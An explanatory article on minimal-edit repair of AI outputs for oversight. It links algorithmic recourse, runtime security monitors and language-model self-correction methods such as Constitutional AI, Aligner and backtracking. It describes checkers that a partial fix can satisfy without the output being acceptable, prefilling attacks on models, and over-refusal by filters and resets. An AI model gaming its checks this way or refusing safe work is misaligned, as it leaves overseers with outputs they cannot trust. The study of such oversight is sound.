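# Minimal-edit repair of AI outputs as a tool for oversight

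## Blocking, resampling and repairing a model's output

In minimal-edit repair, when a check rejects an AI model's output, the overseer changes the output just enough to make it pass instead of discarding it. The overseer is whoever is responsible for the model's output, or a program acting for them. The output may be text, code, or an action such as sending an email. The method takes its mathematics from algorithmic recourse, a branch of machine learning that looks for the smallest change by which a person could reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan. It is also related to older work in computer security on monitors that alter a program's behaviour while the program runs.

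The most obvious alternative to repairing a rejected output is to ask the model to try again. Whether repair is ever safer than another try depends a good deal on how much the check can detect.

### One wrong answer, four responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The model answers 8 g, or "sixteen 500 mg tablets". The limit is 4 g, or eight tablets. The rest of the answer, about spacing the doses and watching for other medicines that contain the same drug, is correct. A checker rejects the answer. The checker might be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a human reviewer. It only needs to sort outputs into passes and failures.

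The overseer can block the answer, so that the user gets either nothing or a notice that no answer is available. This keeps the user from reading the wrong dose, but they don't learn the right one either, and a user with a headache and a full packet of medicine may guess the dose.

Resampling means discarding the answer and drawing new ones from the same model until one passes. The next draw might give 4 g, or it might give 6 g, in which case the checker rejects it and the overseer draws again. If each draw passes independently with probability p, the overseer needs 1/p draws on average. Each new answer is generated without reference to the old one, so the advice on spacing the doses could be better, worse or missing, and the answer could introduce mistakes that the checker cannot detect.

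With replacement, the overseer puts a prepared text where the answer was: follow the leaflet in the packet, or ask a pharmacist. This is safe, and it would be equally safe for a question about ibuprofen, because it owes nothing to what the model wrote. (A block that comes with a polite notice is already most of the way to a replacement.)

Repair keeps the answer and edits it. "8 g" becomes "4 g", "sixteen" becomes "eight", and the advice about spacing and other medicines stays the same.

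### Passing the check and being acceptable

That repair took two edits, and it is easy to miss one of them. If the checker is a simple rule that looks for a daily dose in grams and rejects any figure above 4, changing the 8 to a 4 is enough to pass. The user then reads that an adult may take 4 g a day, or sixteen 500 mg tablets. Sixteen tablets still contain 8 g, so a reader who counts tablets rather than grams will take the same overdose as before.

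An output is acceptable if it meets the overseer's real requirement, whether or not any check can detect this. Here the requirement is roughly that nobody who follows the answer takes more than 4 g. An output that passes the checker but isn't acceptable is a false pass.

Let C be the set of outputs that the checker passes and G the set of acceptable outputs. The overseer can find out whether an output is in C by running the checker. It has no such procedure for G, or it would use that procedure as the checker. False passes are the outputs in C but outside G. The checker can also reject acceptable outputs. For example, the simple rule would reject an answer that mentions 8 g only to warn against it.

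Now take a rejected output x, and a number d(x, x′), the edit cost, for how large a change it takes to get from x to some other output x′. Minimal-edit repair solves this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in C.

The formula selects whichever output the checker would pass that is closest to what the model wrote. G does not appear in the problem, so the overseer gets the nearest passing output, which may not be the nearest acceptable one. The two can differ systematically because fixing half of a fault usually takes fewer edits than fixing all of it. If d counts changed words or figures, "4 g, sixteen tablets" is one edit away from the original and "4 g, eight tablets" is two. If the checker tests only the gram figure, both versions pass and the formula picks the overdose. A better checker, one that multiplied tablets by milligrams, would leave only the second version in C, so the same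 formula would pick the correct dose.

### Where the formula comes from

The formula predates its use on language model outputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without explaining how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused their loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. This counterfactual explanation describes the "closest possible world" in which the decision goes the other way.

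To find that world, Wachter and colleagues turn the usual training procedure around. In training, the data stay fixed and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights. Here the model f stays fixed and the optimiser adjusts the applicant's data, x′, so as to keep this sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term grows as the model's score moves away from the wanted score y′, and the second grows as x′ moves away from the real applicant x. The optimiser starts with a modest λ and solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′. The paper also notes that essentially the same search, called adversarial perturbation, produces the barely visible changes that make an image classifier mislabel a picture. This is a reason to be cautious about treating the nearest passing output as an improvement.

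Knowing the smallest change that would reverse a decision is of little use to an applicant who cannot make that change. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things within their control, such as income, as opposed to things like age. The method looks for the easiest action a for which f(x + a) = +1, where +1 means approval and a must come from the set of actions open to that person. In the paper's hypothetical "flipset" for someone refused credit, the applicant could get approved by going from five credit cards to three, reducing a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings account and a retirement account. If no permitted action would lead to approval, the method proves this to the lender.

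In minimal-edit repair, the rejected output corresponds to the applicant, the edit to the action and the checker to the credit model. The set of permitted actions corresponds to the parts of the output the overseer may change, which might include the figures in an answer but exclude a passage the model has quoted from someone else.

### Why repairs end up at the edge

Solutions to problems of this form have a common feature. They pass, but only just.

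The smallest repair lies on the boundary of the region that passes. Suppose any daily dose up to 4 g passes, the rejected answer gives 8 g, and the size of an edit is the number of grams by which it changes the dose. Lowering the dose to 4 g is an edit of 4 g, while lowering it to 3 g or 2 g is an edit of 5 g or 6 g, so the smallest repair gives exactly 4 g. More generally, if a repair lies inside the passing region with room to spare, moving it slightly back towards the original makes the edit smaller and the answer still passes. Only a repair with no room left can therefore be the smallest.

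It only needs a cost that shrinks as the change shrinks. Ustun and colleagues assume something close to this, namely that doing nothing has zero cost and a larger action never has a lower cost than a smaller one. The linear models they study multiply each feature of the applicant by a weight, add up the results to get a score s, and approve if s is at least zero. If cost is straight-line distance, the shortest route from a negative score to approval has length |s|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of weights, and it ends at a score of exactly zero. The margin, meaning how far inside the passing region the repaired case lies, is therefore also zero.

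A version of the argument also holds for text, although text does not vary continuously. Every edit in a minimal repair is necessary, because if the overseer could undo one and still have a passing output, the repair without that edit would be smaller. How literally a minimal repair sits at "the edge" depends on how edits are measured. In grams, 4 is the nearest passing dose to 8, but in characters, "4 g" and "3 g" are both one keystroke away from "8 g", so the formula does not favor either. A slightly stricter checker would reject a repair that does sit at the edge.

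### Who pays for the change

In recourse, a small change helps the person who has to make it. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, define cost as the effort the individual spends, as distinct from distance. Saving $500 is harder than spending it, although the distance between the two bank balances is the same. Karimi and colleagues would rather tell people which action takes the least effort than describe the most similar applicant who would have been approved.

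An overseer who edits a text, by contrast, can replace "sixteen" with "eight" with almost no effort, and nobody has to live differently for six months as a result. Here d measures how much of the model's output survives rather than effort, so a plain distance is enough.

A less obvious difference is that changes in the world cause other changes, whereas an edit to a text alters only the words edited. A borrower who pays debts regularly, for example, will see their credit score rise without doing anything else. Karimi and colleagues therefore argue that advice on recourse needs a causal model of the applicant's situation. When the overseer changes 8 g to 4 g, the sixteen tablets stay sixteen, so someone has to make any further edits needed to keep the repaired answer consistent.

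The two cases also differ in what counts as success. The applicant wants the classifier's approval because it secures the loan, so a trick that flips the decision might suit them very well. The overseer of a chatbot wants approval only as evidence that the answer is acceptable, so such a trick is useless to the overseer.

It is still unclear why the overseer should want a small change. If editing takes almost no effort, the overseer might as well write a new answer. The best reason for keeping the change small comes from computer security.

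### What security monitors leave open

A runtime monitor sits between an untrusted program and the machine and inspects each action before it takes effect. Early theory treated monitors as devices that could only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treated them as editors of the program's stream of actions and classified them by how they can change it. A truncation automaton can only stop the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own, and an edit automaton can do all of these. Truncation is the same as blocking, while edit automata allow both replacement and repair. Resampling has no counterpart because none of these automata can make the program try again.

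*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) reduces the edit automaton to two moves. Depending on its current state and the action the program attempts next, the automaton either inserts an action into the output or suppresses the program's action. It lets an action through by inserting a copy and suppressing the original, and it halts the program by suppressing everything from then on. It can also hold back a run of possibly illegal actions while the program continues as if they had gone through, then release them once the whole run turns out to be legal.

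A monitor of this kind takes a program's sequence of actions σ and outputs a sequence τ. It should satisfy two conditions for a given policy P. Soundness means that τ always obeys P. Transparency means that if σ already obeys P, τ must be equivalent in meaning to σ.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can be sound by emitting the same fixed stream whatever the program does, or by emitting nothing. Transparency rules this out, but only when the input is good. When the input is bad, the monitor can emit any legal output and still satisfy both conditions.

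Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, ran into this gap more or less by accident. The literature on edit automata had a standard example, a small market in which anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples. Payment may come first, but a customer who takes apples and then does something other than pay has broken the rule. The literature also had a theorem with a recipe for building an automaton to enforce a given policy. Bielova and Massacci tried, as an exercise, to use the theorem to prove that the example's hand-written automaton enforced the market policy. They failed, and then found that the recipe produces an automaton that behaves quite differently. Here are four of the sequences they compared:

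| What the program attempts | Hand-written automaton | Automaton built from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| pay 1, take 1 | take 1, pay 1 | pay 1, take 1 |
| take 1, browse, pay 2, take 2 | warn, take 2, pay 2 | nothing |
| take 1, pay 2, take 2 | warn | nothing |
| pay 1, browse, pay 2, take 2, browse | browse, warn | nothing |

The automata agree on the legal sequence in the first row, since the order of paying and taking makes no difference. In the second row, a customer takes an apple without paying, looks around, and then buys two. The hand-written automaton removes the theft, issues a warning and lets the purchase of two apples stand. The automaton built from the theorem outputs nothing. It holds back every action until the entire sequence so far is legal, and a sequence that begins with an unpaid apple never becomes legal, so it suppresses the legitimate purchase along with the theft.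 Both automata are sound and transparent, and the theory had no other standards by which to prefer one.

The hand-written automaton doesn't repair carefully either. In the second row it loses the harmless browsing, which Bielova and Massacci expected to survive. In the third row it issues a warning and drops a purchase that, on their reading of the policy, should have gone through. Nobody had specified how it should handle bad sequences, so its behavior on them depends on how it happened to be written. They conclude that "the only available theoretical fix is amputation". Bielova and Massacci (2012) make the more general complaint that soundness and transparency alone do not formally distinguish a mechanism that makes a small change from one that drops the whole execution.

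Minimality limits how far a repair may change a bad output, which the two older conditions, soundness and transparency, do not. The repair formula includes all three. Because x′ has to pass, the result is sound, at least as far as the checker is reliable. An output that already passes is its own closest repair, with d = 0, so it stays unchanged, as transparency requires. For the paracetamol answer, minimising d also preserves the correct advice about spacing the doses. Blocking the answer would satisfy soundness and transparency but remove that advice.

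Sometimes several repairs are equally small. *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*, by Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, considers a policy under which a program that has read a secret file may not send anything over the network unless it first records the sending in a log. If a program reads the file and then sends without a log entry, the monitor could insert the entry, suppress the sending, or suppress the reading. Each repair changes one action, but the first may let the secret leak and the other two do not. The paper therefore splits enforcement into stages. The first generates every modification the monitor may make, the second discards those that violate the policy, and the last ranks the rest by a standard that the user supplies. That standard could be closeness to the original. For a policy that every opened file must eventually be closed, it could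 instead be the number of files properly opened and closed, so that a monitor could not deal with one unclosed file by deleting the record of all the others.

Two assumptions of this theory hold less well for AI models. The first is that the policy is a predicate that a computer can decide. The outputs that pass the check are then exactly the acceptable ones (C = G), and a sound monitor produces no false passes. Nobody has such a predicate for medical advice. The second is that the monitor can hold an action back while it decides. Ligatti and colleagues give email as the exception, because a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then take the message back. An overseer who wants to repair an agent's email has to do it before the email is sent, using only what the checker can tell by then.

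## How language models are made to revise their outputs

A security monitor edits by fixed rules, and such rules can also repair text. For example, a rule could find any daily paracetamol dose above 4 g and replace it with "4 g". The edit would be small and the same every time, but it would leave "sixteen tablets" unchanged unless the rule also covered tablet counts. Fixed rules can do little about an answer that is cruel or that misleads the reader gradually over three paragraphs.

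Most published methods use a language model as the editor, either the one that wrote the output or a second one trained for the purpose. Some editors revise the output once it is complete. Others correct each sentence before the model writes the next, or interrupt the model partway through. Researchers mostly built these methods to make text better or safer, and measured whether they did. Few of the methods include a way to keep the new text close to the old.

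### When the author is also the editor

The easiest editor to set up is the model that wrote the output, since it needs only another prompt and no further training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used this method at the AI company Anthropic to make training data for a harmless assistant. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to bait it into harmful answers. After each answer, they used a fixed prompt to ask the model for the specific ways in which the answer was harmful, such as racism or illegality. They then asked it to rewrite the answer to remove "any and all" harmful content.

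In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an invented app. In its critique, the model objects that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. It then revises its answer to advise against the idea and warn of legal trouble. Bai and colleagues paired each user's question with the revised answer, left out everything in between, and trained a model on a large set of these pairs.

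The revision keeps nothing about the app, which is reasonable because the whole answer was the problem. But the same request would also have permitted discarding the whole paracetamol answer, since the instruction was to remove everything harmful, with no mention of keeping anything.

The researchers wrote 16 versions of these instructions, many of them similar and some aimed at particular kinds of harm, and picked one at random for each of four successive revisions. Every answer went through all four revisions, whether it needed them or not. The researchers measured the effect with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers. With each revision, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell. Part of the fall in helpfulness is desirable, because a model trained only on helpfulness presumably gives higher scores to answers that mention the hacking app. The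 scores don't show how much of the fall came from losing harmless material.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. The critique helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when the revisions were improvements. An editor that fixed only the faults listed in such a critique would sometimes have changed text that had nothing wrong with it.

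In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) came closer to asking for a local edit. They used three prompts with one model and no further training. The model first writes a draft, then gives feedback on it, guided by examples of feedback that propose a concrete action and identify the phrases to change. It then revises the draft using that feedback and the record of all earlier rounds. The process repeats until the feedback indicates that no more work is needed, up to a maximum of four rounds.

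The third prompt lets the model change anything in the draft, even when the feedback names specific phrases. In one of their examples, the draft is a short program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2. The refined program is a good repair but a large edit, since it consists of the formula and keeps none of the loop.

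Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In conversation, GPT-4's refined replies were preferred in 74.6% of comparisons and its unrefined replies in 25.4%. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, refinement raised its score from 15% to 45%. In mathematics, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's did not change, because the models could not find their own mistakes. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, scores rose by more than 5 points, so the models could correct some mistakes that they could not find themselves.

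Specific feedback helped most when the task required changes throughout a text. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. The main results on the seven tasks compare up to four rounds of refinement with a single draft, so on their own they don't show whether the same effort spent on fresh drafts would have worked as well.

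*SafeBehavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent design, limits how often the loop runs. The model first summarises the user's intent, which helps to expose disguised requests, and stops if that intent is plainly harmful. Otherwise it writes an answer and assesses it, and a confidence score determines whether the answer is sent, replaced with a refusal or rewritten. Only uncertain answers are rewritten, so safe ones should reach the user unchanged. The model is told to preserve the user's intent when rewriting, but a completely new answer can do that as well as a lightly edited one. And because the model rewrites only when it is unsure whether its answer is harmful, it is not well placed to judge when the rewrite is no longer harmful.

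### A second model that copies and corrects

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate, small language model to correct the answers of a larger "upstream" model. The small model, also called Aligner, takes the user's question and the upstream answer as input and writes a corrected answer. It does not need access to the upstream model's weights, so a single trained Aligner can correct many models, including those that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface.

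The training data are triples of question, answer and corrected answer. Ji and colleagues collected about 27,000 questions and had a range of open models answer them. GPT-4, Meta's Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then corrected the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. The human annotators, who handled about 27% of the corrections, first wrote a harmless answer, then wrote the final correction while looking at both the original and the harmless version.

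Training minimises the average of

−log μ(corrected answer | question, original answer),

where μ is the probability that Aligner assigns to the corrected answer. This is ordinary supervised training with one addition, the original answer in the input. Before it begins, there is a warm-up in which the "corrected" answer is simply the original again, so that the model first learns to copy. Ji and colleagues compare this to residual networks, in which each layer learns only what to add to its input. On both of the safety datasets they tried, the warm-up improved the final results.

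Among methods that work on finished text, Aligner's initial training to copy answers comes closest to a preference for small edits. It resembles the transparency condition for security monitors, because it teaches Aligner to leave good answers alone. But when an answer is bad, nothing in the training objective penalizes distance from the original, so Aligner learns to make edits about as large as those made by the people and models who wrote the corrections in its training data.

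To calculate a gain, Ji and colleagues count how often judges prefer the corrected answer, subtract how often they prefer the original, and divide by the number of comparisons, including ties. A gain of 20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses in a hundred comparisons. On two sets of questions about dangerous subjects, corrections by the 7-billion-parameter Aligner produced average gains of 21.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness across 11 upstream models. For GPT-4, the gains were 17.5% and 26.9%. The paper's abstract reports a much higher helpfulness gain of 68.9%, which matches the average of two other tests, one on empathy in conversation and one on summarising dialogues.

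The same Aligner lowered GPT-4's truthfulness by 1.2% and Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness by 6.6% on one of the two safety sets. It changed GPT-4's results on competition mathematics by about 0.1%, which is what one would hope for from a small editor that mostly copies answers it could not have produced.

The average lengths of answers before and after correction give a rough idea of how large the edits are. Claude 2's answers more than tripled, from 26 to 90, which is not a small edit, and GPT-4's grew from 80 to 128. Ji and colleagues explain that models like GPT-4 often refuse outright and that Aligner fills in information around the refusal. Llama2-70B-Chat's answers shrank from 286 to 210. Alpaca-7B's hardly changed in length (67 before, 66 after), but it had the least safety training of the upstream models, and in one published example Aligner kept only the subject of its answer, replacing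 a list of ways to hurt someone with advice to talk to the person.

Another example from the Aligner paper shows partial copying. A user is proud of a shelf built from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat's answer contains congratulations and an offer to help with any concerns about stability or durability. The 13-billion-parameter Aligner copies the first three sentences word for word. It then removes the mention of stability, adds an assurance that the shelf will be sturdy, though nobody has inspected it, and ends with a long, muddled sentence about support and encouragement. The result is warmer, but copying did not preserve the mention of stability, which was the part that needed protection.

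Ji and colleagues found a way to adjust how much Aligner edits. They compared its internal activations when it copies with those when it corrects, extracted a direction that separates the two, and added multiples of that direction to the activations while the model ran. They measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the original. The amount of editing rose almost linearly with the multiple (R² about 0.93). An overseer could in principle use this method to limit edits, but Aligner might then leave the harmful sentence unchanged while still editing other parts of the text.

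### Correcting each sentence before the next

An editor that waits for the whole answer can fix an error but miss the text that depends on it, as in the paracetamol example, where someone corrects the grams but leaves the tablets at sixteen. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead edits the answer as it is being written. The upstream model writes one sentence, and a small corrector copies or rewrites it. The upstream model then continues from the corrected version as if it had written that sentence itself, and this repeats until the answer ends.

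If the dose in grams and the number of tablets are in separate sentences, a corrector that edits during generation can change 8 g to 4 g before the upstream model writes "sixteen tablets", and a competent model will then probably write "eight". Editing during generation thus partly restores the knock-on effects that a change has in algorithmic recourse. However, the rest of the answer is no longer the one the model would have given without the edit. Changing one sentence may change everything after it, so a small edit can lead to a very different final answer.

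The models that prepared the training data worked under the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good." Keeping the good limits the edits, but improving the neutral extends them to sentences with nothing wrong in them.

In the headline result, a corrector with 2 billion parameters improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, on the same wins-minus-losses scale. Both figures come from the seventh round of correction. In six of the seven rounds reported before it, harmlessness was negative, by as much as 32.7%, meaning that judges more often found the corrected answer more harmful. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1% in an early round and had fallen to 9.9% by the last one listed. Lou and colleagues attribute this fall to answers becoming too wordy, and they also describe the evaluation as unstable. Because the scores vary so much between rounds, the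 choice of round affects the reported improvement about as much as the method does.

The gains in mathematics are smaller and steadier. Accuracy rose with the number of corrected sentences, and an 8-billion-parameter corrector eventually raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5%. Stream Aligner also shows the user its first word sooner than Aligner, which must wait for the complete upstream answer and took ten times as long.

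### Taking text back during generation

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ordinarily it cannot delete one it has written. If an answer starts badly, the model tends to continue it badly. Attackers exploit this by "prefilling", which means writing the start of the model's answer themselves and letting the model continue.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gave models a special reset token. When the model produces it, the surrounding software discards everything written so far and shows the user only what comes after. The researchers took unsafe answers, cut them off at a point where a safety classifier already judged them unsafe, and trained the model to follow the fragment with the reset token and a safe answer. They did not train it to produce the fragment. A second stage of training used pairs of better and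 worse outputs, some of which taught the model not to reset a good answer.

On 1,033 dangerous prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Scores on a general test of conversation rose a little for Llama and fell a little for Gemma. The same classifier, Llama Guard 2, both selected the training examples and judged the results, so these figures leave out any unsafe answers that it mistook for safe ones.

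A reset always discards the whole draft, so the method does not keep edits small. It amounts to resampling once, except that the rejected draft stays in the model's context and can inform the next attempt. The Llama model reset itself on 49.9% of the dangerous prompts, although without the reset token it gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some resets discarded safe drafts. On these prompts the user waited about a second longer for the first useful word. Making the token slightly less likely removed most of the delay while reducing safety only slightly. On ordinary questions the models hardly ever reset.

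Starting over makes less sense when a model has written two pages of sound code and one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back only as far as the fault. The model produces a marker, repeats the offending passage exactly, produces a second marker, and writes the replacement. Each kind of violation has its own markers, so a provider can turn some corrections off, for example for a medical researcher who needs the model to discuss medical matters.

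To make the training data, Sel and colleagues had a model write answers that turn harmful at some point, along with a correction for each harmful passage. In one example they gave it, about good leaders, "He is smart and confident" becomes "They are smart and confident", and the answer continues. Of the methods here, this one is the most clearly built for local repair. It allows larger changes than in this example, but its format confines each edit to the passage the model has copied out, and long edits are slow because the model must first repeat every word it removes.

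In a test of 100 answers that begin helpfully and then turn toxic, the attack succeeded 52% of the time against an ordinary version of Gemma 2 9B, 45% against one trained to reset, and 9% against one with BSAFE. The test suits BSAFE, which Sel and colleagues designed for faults in mid-answer. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks changed by at most half a point.

That last result turned out to be misleading. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), which involved several of the same researchers, compared a model trained on BSAFE-style data with a standard one in ordinary conversation. The BSAFE-style model won only 28.2% of the comparisons, a weakness the mathematics benchmarks had not shown. Its training answers were generic and of low quality. Because another model had written them, they were also partly off-policy, meaning text the model would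 not plausibly have produced itself.

The new method instead starts from a good answer, inserts a harmful passage at a plausible point, and trains the model to delete the passage and continue with the original text. The win rate recovered to 49.4% with this data. Each example also has a known correct repair, the original answer, which repair data usually lacks. Faults that a model produces by itself may not be possible to remove as cleanly as inserted passages.

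The correction is simpler than in BSAFE. The model names the kind of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and a fixed rule in the surrounding software deletes them from the end of the text. The software has to hold back the latest words briefly so that the user does not read them first, much as an edit automaton holds back a doubtful action. This used about 70 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE's copying, and deleting 300 tokens now takes no more effort than deleting three.

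After this training comes reinforcement learning, in which a second language model acts as a critic and the model receives a reward for each complete output:

| What happens in the output | Reward |
|---|---|
| No deletion, and the text is safe | +1 |
| No deletion, and the text contains a violation | −1 |
| The model deletes text that contained no violation | −0.5 |
| The model deletes a violation, and what remains is safe, coherent and useful | +1 |
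| The model deletes a violation, and what remains is unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

The rewards in the table don't depend on the number of deleted tokens. A model that has written 300 good words and one insult receives +1 whether it deletes only the insult or deletes everything and writes something else that is good. The only pressure towards short deletions comes from the earlier examples, which stay in the training mix at a low weight and in which the deletion roughly matches the inserted passage.

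The safety results are still strong. Attackers who planted harmful text in the middle of an answer succeeded 68% to 81% of the time against ordinary models, but only 3% to 7% of the time against models trained with the new method. Training on the rebuilt examples alone, without reinforcement learning, did about as well (3% to 6%). Reinforcement learning made more difference on plain harmful requests, which succeeded 24% to 28% of the time against ordinary models, 14% to 17% after training on the examples alone, and 1% or 2% after the full method. When Sel and colleagues prevented one of the fully trained models from backtracking, the success rate of these requests rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the model's safety came from taking harmful text back and little from having learned not to write it. Scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed. The models tested were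 versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with 1 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller and older than the leading models of 2026.

### Editing images instead of refusing them

Services that generate images from text usually rely on filters that block suspicious requests or images. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model to edit the image instead. The model examines the request and the image, describes what is wrong, produces a changed image, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to change.

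They compared it with four filters on images that GPT-4o had labelled as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe images that each method wrongly refused, on three sets of requests:

| Method | I2P | SneakyPrompt | OVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentGuard (filters requests) | 29.32% | 24.69% | 16.75% |
| GuardT2I (filters requests) | 0.78% | 1.23% | 0.83% |
| LLaVAGuard (filters images) | 16.93% | 15.00% | 10.47% |
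| ImageGuard (filters images) | 37.67% | 30.86% | 31.42% |
| SafeEditor | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.13% |

The comparison favors SafeEditor more than it appears to. A filter decides once, whereas SafeEditor gets three rounds of editing, and an image counts as refused only if SafeEditor still rejects it after the third. If SafeEditor needlessly alters a harmless picture and then accepts the result, the table records no error, even though the user didn't get the picture they should have. How often SafeEditor changes safe images would be a more informative measure. The figures also cover only wrong refusals, so a filter that let every image through would score zero, the best possible result.

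SafeEditor was trained on unsafe images paired with newly generated replacements, rather than with edited versions of the same images. To produce each replacement, GPT-4o examined an image, explained what was unsafe and wrote a slightly different request, from which an image generator drew a new picture. In one case the original shows a person with an insulting sign, and the new request was for a person holding a sign with a positive message. The pictures often look alike because the requests are similar, but no step in this procedure compares them. Zhang and colleagues chose this procedure because image-editing tools need concrete instructions, and it can be hard to write one that captures what makes a picture unsafe.

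On two sets of harmful requests, SafeEditor raised the share of safe images from 85.3% to 94.4%. PromptGuard, a competing method that alters the request before generating an image, reached 96.9%, but its images matched the original request much less closely. PromptGuard lowered the match score from 33.6 to 25.1, while SafeEditor lowered it to 32.6.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that their edits are perceptually minimal, but their evidence doesn't show this. They use LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, and report scores of 0.5073 for the edited images and 0.5074 for the unedited ones. An image's LPIPS distance from itself is zero, so the unedited images must have been compared with something else. Two images can be equally distant from a third and still look very different from each other.

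## Measuring the size of an edit

The repair formula selects the nearest output that passes, and which output is nearest depends on the choice of edit cost d. Two reasonable choices can lead to different repairs from the same candidates.

Suppose a bank would approve a refused applicant after either of two changes. One raises income by 6 units. The other raises income and savings by 4 units each, where a unit is some standard amount that makes the two comparable. Absolute distance adds up the changes:

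d(x, x′) = Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ|.

This gives 6 for the first change and 8 for the second. Squared distance adds up their squares:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ (x′ₖ − xₖ)².

This gives 36 and 32, so the second change is now smaller. Squaring penalizes large individual changes heavily, which spreads the edit over several features, whereas absolute distance tends to concentrate it in a few.

### What a change costs a person

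The comparable units have to come from somewhere. In raw numbers, £1,000 of extra income would count a thousand times as much as one credit card fewer. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each absolute change by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median distance between people's values for feature k and the population median. One unit is then a typical gap between a person and the median, and a few very rich people hardly affect it. Karimi and colleagues also describe a mixture of four measures with adjustable weights: the number of features changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest single change.

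Ustun and colleagues measure a change by how far it moves the applicant relative to other people. One version of this percentile shift is

cost(a; x) = maxₖ |Qₖ(xₖ + aₖ) − Qₖ(xₖ)|,

where Qₖ(v) is the share of the population whose value for feature k is v or less. A £5,000 rise is costly where it would overtake many earners and cheap where it would overtake few. Karimi and colleagues illustrate the idea with school grades, where climbing from the 50th to the 55th percentile is easier than climbing from the 90th to the 95th. The formula above misses that difference, since both moves are 5 points. A logarithmic version can capture it by using the share of people still ahead, which falls from 50% to 45% in the first case and halves from 10% to 5% in the second.

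These formulas all infer effort from population data, but one could also ask people. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes an earlier method by Rawal and Lakkaraju that infers one cost function for everybody from pairwise comparisons between features, although the comparisons came from simulated users.

Yadav and colleagues object to that last step because a single cost function produces the same advice for two people with the same income and debts, even if they find different changes difficult. A parent of small children may find evening classes almost impossible and a change of job fairly easy, while a coworker finds the opposite.

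Their alternative, Expected Minimum Cost, doesn't require knowing anyone's true costs. It samples M plausible cost functions C₁, …, C_M and looks for a set S of suggestions that minimises

(1/M) Σᵢ min over s in S of Cost(x, s; Cᵢ).

The inner minimum reflects the assumption that a person who receives several suggestions will take the easiest one. Suppose half of all applicants find studying easy (difficulty 0.1) and working longer hours hard (0.9), the other half find the reverse, and a mixture of the two has a difficulty of 0.4 for everyone. If the bank can make only one suggestion, it should suggest the mixture, because the other two each have an average difficulty of 0.5. If it can make two, it should suggest studying and longer hours, since everyone then has an option with a difficulty of 0.1.

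To sample a cost function, the method picks a random set of features that the person is willing to change and gives each a random preference score. It then combines two measures of effort, percentile shift and the number of steps (going from high school to a master's degree takes two), and lowers the cost of changing the preferred features. On two standard datasets, up to 25.89 percentage points more simulated users received a suggestion whose cost was acceptable to them than with rival methods. Human evaluators preferred its suggestions 57% of the time, against 25% for those from Ustun and colleagues' method. The difference is in the direction Yadav and colleagues expected, but the two methods also search for solutions differently, so this isn't a clean test of the single-cost assumption.

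An overseer who sends a user one repaired answer is like the bank with one suggestion. The set S has one member, so the formula becomes an ordinary average, and the best choice may be a compromise that suits nobody particularly well. If a human reviewer can choose among several repairs, it makes more sense to generate ones that differ in what they preserve.

### Counting words and comparing meanings

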